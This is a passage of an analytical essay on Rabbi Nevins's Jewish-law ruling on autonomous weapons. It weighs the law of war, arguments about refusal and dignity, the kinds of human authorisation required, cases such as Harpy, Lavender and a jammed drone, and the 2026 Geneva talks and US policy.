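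Nevins revised his view of machines in 2023, in New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*. He admitted that language models had surprised even people who had studied the subject for years, and wrote that machines now studied the world's data and drew their own conclusions. Their ability to talk mattered to him because in the Talmud's story of the golem, a rabbi recognises an artificial man by his failure to answer when spoken to, and later rabbis treated speech as a mark of humanity. Once machines could talk, Nevins gave speech less weight. He pointed out that a person who cannot speak is still a person, and that human life is sacred because we are "made from other people in the image of God". He still considered a language model a tool, with no sense of meaning and no moral responsibility for its errors.

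By late 2026, language models carry out long tasks, choose their own methods and refuse some requests, so it is no longer true that machines in general cannot refuse, although it may be true of a missile that hunts for radar. It is harder to say whether a trained refusal is a free choice or one more instruction, and Nevins concedes that people's free will is also disputed. His claim that machines judge badly therefore needs new evidence for each new system, but his claim about authority does not depend on performance, because no improvement would make a machine mortal or give it human parents.

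### Would the Jewish law of war change the answer?

Nevins argues from individual self-defence and hardly uses the Jewish law of war, which has its own sources in Deuteronomy 20 and in chapters 5 to 7 of Maimonides's Laws of Kings. Maimonides distinguishes an obligatory war, such as defence against an attacker, from a discretionary war that a king fights to enlarge his territory or reputation. A discretionary war needs the consent of the high court, the Sanhedrin. In both kinds of war, the army must offer peace before it attacks. When it besieges a city, it must leave one side open for people to flee, and it may not cut down fruit trees. Officers send home a man who is afraid or has just built a house, except in an obligatory war, when everyone fights.

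Some of this would weaken Nevins's case. An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks is not about to kill anyone, so the law of the pursuer would not ordinarily permit an attack on him. The law of war allows armies to attack each other without checking whether each soldier is an immediate threat. If the law of war applies, the duty to use the least force protects enemy fighters much less, and one objection to a lethal machine becomes much weaker. An obligatory war might even help Brafman, since an army with a duty to defend its people could have a duty to use the weapons that do it best.

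Other rules support human control, but at an earlier stage. The Sanhedrin has to deliberate, and somebody has to offer terms. Berman values these procedures because they restrain an impulsive king, and he worries that a robot army would remove another restraint, the need for soldiers willing to fight. But the procedures govern the decision to go to war and the conduct of a siege, so a government could follow all of them and then attack the city with autonomous weapons.

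Berman discusses these sources and explains why they do not settle the matter. They deal with whether a war is legitimate and whom an army may attack, but the question about autonomous weapons is what kind of agent may do the killing. He also notes that neither the Bible nor early rabbinic law has a systematic rule protecting civilians. Deuteronomy 20 commands the army to kill all the men of a captured city that had refused peace terms. A rabbi who wants to limit killing therefore has good reason to start from self-defence instead.

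Modern protections could also enter Jewish law through the principle that the law of the land is binding. According to Berman, some Zionist rabbis accepted the authority of international law under this principle, though others deny that it can limit national security. On the first view, a treaty against autonomous weapons could acquire halakhic force.

Nevins's ruling is probably consistent with the Jewish law of war, but it does not follow from it. Nothing in these chapters forbids a machine from carrying out an otherwise lawful attack, so he would still need to show that machines lack the authority to kill.

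### Genesis 9:6 and the power to refuse

Berman finds that premise in Genesis 9:6, which says of a murderer that "by humans his blood shall be shed". He argues that if even a murderer must be killed by a human, the same should hold for an enemy. He also argues that since Jewish law requires a human to slaughter animals, it can hardly require less when a person is killed.

Neither argument is decisive, because the verse concerns the punishment of murderers and the rules of slaughter determine which meat Jews may eat. Nevins mentions Berman's reading in a footnote without relying on it, and lists two other uses of the same Hebrew phrase. Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi took it to mean that the law of murder protects only someone formed inside a human being, which excludes the golem. Rabbi Ishmael derived from it a ban on abortion for non-Jews. Since the phrase has been used to support three different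 conclusions, it is weak support for any one of them.

Berman's argument from refusal is better. He thinks a moral agent must be able to recognise an illegal order and refuse it, as Saul's guards did when he ordered them to kill the priests of Nob. Armies, however, want weapons that obey, and he doubts that programmers would or could build a real power of refusal into one. Arkin's machine would block unlawful attacks, but a commander who wanted a massacre might be able to switch the block off, whereas he cannot switch off his officers' ability to refuse. Human refusal often fails to prevent the killing. When the guards refused, Saul turned to Doeg the Edomite, who killed eighty-five priests, but Saul did have to find someone else willing to do it. The argument holds even if machines judge better than the average soldier, and a secular reader can accept it. It also favours having a person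 in the loop who can decline to approve an attack over having one who only hears about it later.

### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Many secular critics say that killing by machine violates the victim's dignity. Mois Navon, a rabbi and computer engineer, has given two different answers. In *Ethics & AI*, he calls the objection a category error and denies that these weapons do any further harm to dignity in war. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025), he accepts that a machine unable to recognise human worth treats the people it kills as objects. But he ranks social harmony and saving life above dignity, and concludes that concern for dignity need not hold back armies or police.

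The first answer leaves no harm to weigh, whereas the second accepts that there is a harm and depends on the weapons actually saving lives. The second is also harder to defend for police than for armies, because police usually face individuals whom they might arrest or disable, and the duty to use the least force applies most directly in such cases.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes how critics who appeal to dignity have failed to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Land mines, for example, also kill without recognising the victim's worth. This is less of a problem for Nevins because his argument is mainly about who may decide to kill, and much less about what the victim suffers.

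### Does the weapon decide at all?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Heller (2023) attacks both of Nevins's claims, though he is writing about secular critics. He argues that these critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. Real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, and he expects machines eventually to obey the laws of war better than people ever have. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, also want less cruel wars but disagree substantially with him about the benefits and dangers of the weapons. Heller takes one objection seriously, that wars may be easier to start if fewer people die in them. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

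He answers the claim about authority by arguing that an autonomous weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself. Whenever it kills, a person has already decided to kill. Abraham makes the same point about a proposed system that would retaliate automatically for rocket fire. He asks what difference it makes whether someone pulls a trigger or builds a machine that pulls it.

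This is awkward for Nevins, because his argument from agency also treats the machine as a tool and its user as the one who acts. If a person has always decided, every autonomous weapon already satisfies the rule that only people may decide to kill. The rule must therefore mean something narrower. Nevins objects to letting a machine "differentiate among human targets and decide whom to kill", which suggests that a person must choose the particular target, not just a description that the target happens to fit. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, similarly wanted a human being to "decide afresh" each time.

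Heller thinks such demands rest on a romantic picture of war in which soldiers kill face to face. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, but whoever orders the shelling chooses a place and a time and can find out who is there. An officer who releases a weapon to search a valley for men with rifles decides much less, because if it attacks a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his sheep, nobody has considered whether that man should die.

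## What the ruling forbids and permits in practice

Nevins would prefer that no army use autonomous weapons against people, and writes that this "should be our primary position". He then proposes a weaker rule, under which governments should amend the laws of war so that fully autonomous systems cannot attack people without "specific human permission". This would still allow an attack once somebody had given permission. He probably expected to settle for the weaker rule, since dozens of armed forces already had semi-autonomous weapons in 2019.

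For armies that keep such weapons, Nevins suggests having operators on duty around the clock to authorise lethal attacks. He writes only that human control "may require" this, so it is one way to comply rather than a rule. He is firmer that humans must always control pre-emptive force, meaning force against people who have not yet attacked. Brody describes a choice of this kind in Sapir. During the Gaza strike of 2003, Israel could have sent drones after every car in which the Hamas leaders fled, he writes, but the defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, rejected this. Under Nevins's ruling, a person has to make that choice even when the targets are about to get away.

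Nevins treats attacks on objects differently from attacks on people. He writes that autonomous defences against "missiles or malware" are "one thing" and weapons that select people and attack them without consent are "quite another". He also counts mines and sensors as inanimate targets. He does not state outright that halakhah permits autonomous attacks on objects, but the contrast implies that it does.

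### Permission, consent, direction and authorisation

Nevins describes the required human role in four ways, and they do not demand the same thing.

| Wording | The least that would satisfy it | Is a power to cancel enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "specific human permission" | A person approves this particular attack | No |
| "human consent" | A person knows of the attack and accepts it | Perhaps, if the operator is watching |
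| "human direction" | A person sets the task | Yes, and even less might do |
| "authorize lethal actions" | A person approves the attack, or possibly a whole series in advance | No |

"Human direction" comes from the sentence that ends Nevins's discussion of weapons, and it is the weakest of the four. A general directs an army without choosing whom each soldier shoots, and an officer who sends a drone to search a valley for men with rifles has directed it too. On this reading, the sentence would forbid almost nothing, because somebody launches every weapon.

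"Consent" is harder to define. Talmudic law sometimes treats silence as agreement, so an operator who watches an attack develop and does nothing has arguably consented to it, but an operator who is asleep has not.

In his formal ruling, Nevins writes that humans must "supervise AI systems and authorize lethal actions", so supervision alone is presumably not enough. He leaves open whether a person may authorise many attacks at once, such as every attack on armed men in a valley before noon. Requiring "specific" permission would exclude that. The most coherent reading of his statements together is that a person must be in the loop, approving each attack on people before it happens.

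### An interceptor and a radar

The ruling clearly permits an interceptor that destroys an incoming rocket, because the rocket has nobody aboard and waiting for human approval could kill the people below. Nevins speaks well of Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, because it combines human and automatic operation. Trophy, the Israeli tank defence, is also acceptable when it shoots down a rocket, but not if it fires without human approval at the crew who launched it.

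Even an interceptor can kill people if it misidentifies its target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its operators trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The permission to attack objects therefore has to depend on good grounds for thinking that nobody is inside. The incident also shows that human approval adds little protection if the person approving has no information beyond the machine's classification.

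Harpy, the Israeli weapon that searches for radars, is a harder case. Nevins lists sensors among inanimate targets, so he seems to allow it. But a radar station may have a crew, and a commander who launches Harpy at one can expect to kill them. That makes the attack a "lethal action", whether or not the weapon can detect the crew.

Nevins can hardly defend Harpy by arguing that the commander aims at the radar and merely foresees the deaths of its crew. That argument relies on the doctrine of double effect, which Nevins discusses in connection with the trolley problem, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. He is not impressed by the doctrine, remarking that the bystander's intention means little to the person tied to the track.

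The same problem arises with tanks, trucks and aircraft, which are also objects, and most of which carry people. If only what the sensors look for counts as the target, an army could avoid the ruling by building weapons that search for vehicles. Much of the killing in a war between modern armies could then go ahead without anyone's approval. The ruling makes more sense if an "object" means a target with nobody in it or beside it, as far as a careful officer can tell. Someone would then have to approve a Harpy attack on a radar with a crew, and the army would lose much of the advantage of launching Harpy without knowing where the radar is. Nevins does not go this far. He mentions Harpy only in a footnote, as an example of Israeli technology, and neither approves nor condemns it.

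### Cancelling an attack, or approving it in seconds

An operator who can only cancel an attack does not satisfy the ruling when the targets are people, because she has not authorised the attack. If she looks away at the wrong moment, the weapon kills someone no person chose. She may still be accountable, since a commander could fairly ask why she did not stop an attack she had time to stop.

An operator who has to approve each attack may contribute just as little. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine of Lavender, a program the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to mark men as suspected militants. One of the six intelligence officers he interviewed said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the program was wrong in about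 10 per cent of cases. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined each target independently.

Lavender only produced names, and people carried out the bombing, so it was not an autonomous weapon. If the officers' account is right, the procedure satisfied all four of Nevins's wordings, because a person gave specific permission to attack a particular man. It would still conflict with his reasoning, because he objects to giving a machine authority to "differentiate among human targets". The machine did nearly all the differentiating, since an officer who checked only that the target was a man did not consider whether he was a fighter.

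Nevins does not say how much an operator must know before approving an attack. His remarks about Jewish law's caution over evidence suggest that the operator should at least see why the machine chose a particular person, and have enough time and authority to refuse. Without such a condition, an army could comply with the ruling by having someone approve every attack without reviewing it.

### The jammed drone

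Nevins returned to weapons in a London lecture, where he discussed his example of the jammed drone whose target, a troop carrier, has moved among children. It was almost certainly the twentieth Louis Jacobs Memorial Lecture, which he gave at New London Synagogue on July 6, 2026. The summary in Masorti Judaism's *The 20th Annual Louis Jacobs Memorial Lecture* (2026) covers the same subjects as The JC's report, including autonomous drones, driverless cars and the Sabbath.

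The drone satisfies even the strictest of the 2019 wordings, at least at takeoff, because the commander has given specific permission to attack one vehicle. But he gave it when the vehicle stood alone in a field, and nobody looks again before the drone strikes. Nevins has never said how long a permission lasts. His argument holds only if the permission lapses when the facts that justified it change, and a commander who has lost contact cannot know whether those facts have changed.

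The time between the decision to strike and the strike itself matters a great deal. On some Ukrainian drones, the pilot picks the target on a screen and the software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the signal. The explosion follows within seconds, so the drone is carrying out a decision the pilot has just made. To comply with the ruling, however, a drone that flies alone for an hour would have to turn back when it lost contact, or its commander would have to confine it to a place where civilians could not plausibly appear.

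Nevins's conclusion in the lecture was looser. The JC reports that he wanted a human "in the mix" wherever a machine might cause a death, because people have a sense of responsibility and can answer for their mistakes. An operator who could only cancel the machine's action would arguably be in the mix. But Nevins was speaking to a general audience, and he probably wasn't retreating from the requirement of authorisation.

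In London he also went further than in 2019 on the goring ox, suggesting that the biblical distinction might apply to machines. A user could be more liable for a machine that had already caused problems than for one he reasonably expected to be safe. On that view, an army could be more liable for its drones if it knows the enemy jams them and has seen them strike the wrong things as a result.

### The cost of waiting for a person

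Nevins concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons against people, even in emergencies. He accepts military strategists' expectation that a side that keeps people in the loop for every lethal action will be at a disadvantage. A drone that turns back whenever it loses contact, for example, is easy to defeat. But he reasons that once the weapons are part of an arsenal, people are unlikely to keep constant control of them. The disadvantage makes people more likely to give up control, because a losing army will be tempted to let its weapons act without waiting for their operators.

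This is a good reason to distrust a rule that allows the weapons only if someone approves each attack. It is also a problem for Nevins, because his fallback is such a rule. But if one side obeys a ban, its soldiers and civilians may die for lack of a faster weapon.

Nevins concludes that a self-driving car should put its own occupants first in a crash where someone is bound to die. He bases this on a Talmudic story about two travellers, one of whom has only enough water to get one of them to safety (Bava Metzia 62a). Ben Petora taught that they should share the water and both die, so that neither has to watch the other's death. Rabbi Akiva, whom Nevins follows, taught that "your life precedes the life of your fellow". A government could use the same reasoning to argue that its soldiers' lives come before those of foreigners.

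Rabbi Akiva lets the traveller keep his own water, but does not let him kill his companion to get water. Rabbi Ephraim Oshry relied on this difference in the Kovno ghetto during the Holocaust, when he ruled on whether Jewish officials could hand out work permits that would protect only some of the ghetto's workers. He held that a person may save himself even if this passively puts someone else in danger, but may not actively kill. By that standard, an army may not kill a bystander to protect its own soldiers, though the law of the pursuer allows it to kill an attacker. It is harder to decide whether a machine may kill an attacker without approval when people would die during the wait.

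Just before he turns to weapons, Nevins makes an exception for cases where the delay of consulting a person "will imperil human life". If gunmen rushed a border village at night, an automatic gun could stop them at once, but its operator would need thirty seconds to understand what was happening. Taken literally, the exception would allow the gun to fire without waiting for the operator.

Nevins does not repeat the exception when he discusses weapons, and he had a good reason to leave it out. In battle, almost any delay endangers somebody, so commanders could use the exception to justify nearly every attack. But his formal ruling requires people to authorise lethal actions in transport as well as in war, and mentions no exception for either. The exception must still apply to car crashes, so it is hard to argue from this omission that he withdrew it for weapons. His insistence on control of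 *pre-emptive* force also suggests that he might be less strict about returning fire.

The text as a whole suggests that Nevins allows no exception for weapons that kill people. But his reasons would support a narrow one for a fixed gun that a person has switched on to defend a particular place. The gun could fire only at people already attacking, and could use lethal force only if nothing less would stop them. Nevins would probably reply that armies would soon stretch the meaning of "attacking". Keeping operators on duty all night would shorten the delay without requiring an exception, though it would not remove the delay entirely.

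The disadvantage would also shrink if both sides gave up the same weapons. Nevins cites Scharre's advice that the United States should work even with hostile countries on AI safety. He notes in a footnote that China had backed a ban while announcing progress on drone swarms. A ban therefore has to bind the strongest military powers, and they must be able to trust each other to keep it.

### The talks in Geneva

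The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2026. The best chance was a conference that began in Geneva on November 16 on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, describes a plan by an Irish-led group of 50 states for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

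On November 21 the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favorably. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, is more critical in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He says that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at about 3:30 a.m.

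Nevins had asked for a change in the laws of war that would forbid attacks on people without specific permission. The agreement contains no prohibition and leaves open whether the result will bind anyone. Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue one elsewhere. They could probably agree on stronger rules without Russia and the United States, but their own armies would then face the disadvantage Nevins describes.

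### American and Israeli policy

According to Bot Mutiny, the United States largely favours letting each country set its own controls within the existing laws of war. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons has been Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, whose language Nevins calls "guarded". The original version let supervised weapons choose their own targets when defending bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, but not if the targets were people. Nevins draws a similar line between objects and people. However, the directive's general standard is looser. The 2023 version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an officer's judgment before launch might be enough to meet.

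How the directive applies also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on this and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), which would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These changes don't mean that American officers have stopped approving individual attacks. But Nevins expected human control to weaken once autonomous weapons became an ordinary part of an arsenal, and the United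 States is moving towards having such an arsenal.

Bot Mutiny reports that Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing a timetable for binding rules. Israel has long argued that existing law is sufficient. On that view, a weapon is acceptable if its users can follow the principles of distinction and proportionality. Nevins would still want a person to approve each killing.

It is unclear how often armies already use weapons that Nevins's ruling would forbid. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but no army has introduced them widely. If they are right, the ruling matters most for now for systems that keep a person involved, such as target lists that officers approve in seconds and drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilot.

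### What religious bodies have said

Pope Leo XIV has urged governments to act before autonomous weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News. His predecessor, Francis, told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, which is almost exactly Nevins's position.

Steven Mandel represents FJMC International, the Conservative Jewish movement's organisation of men's clubs, at the United Nations. In an article for the organisation, he calls autonomous weapons "not so much immoral as amoral", because they cannot reflect on what they do or recognise a person's worth. He would accept them under human judgment, with limits on their targets and a means of deactivating them. This is less strict than Nevins's primary position, and a weapon whose operator could only cancel an attack might satisfy it. The article is one member's argument, not a resolution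 of the movement.

These similarities are not evidence that the responsum influenced anyone. The Vatican was already speaking against autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, five years before Nevins wrote. Mandel, who wrote for an organisation in Nevins's movement, does not mention him.
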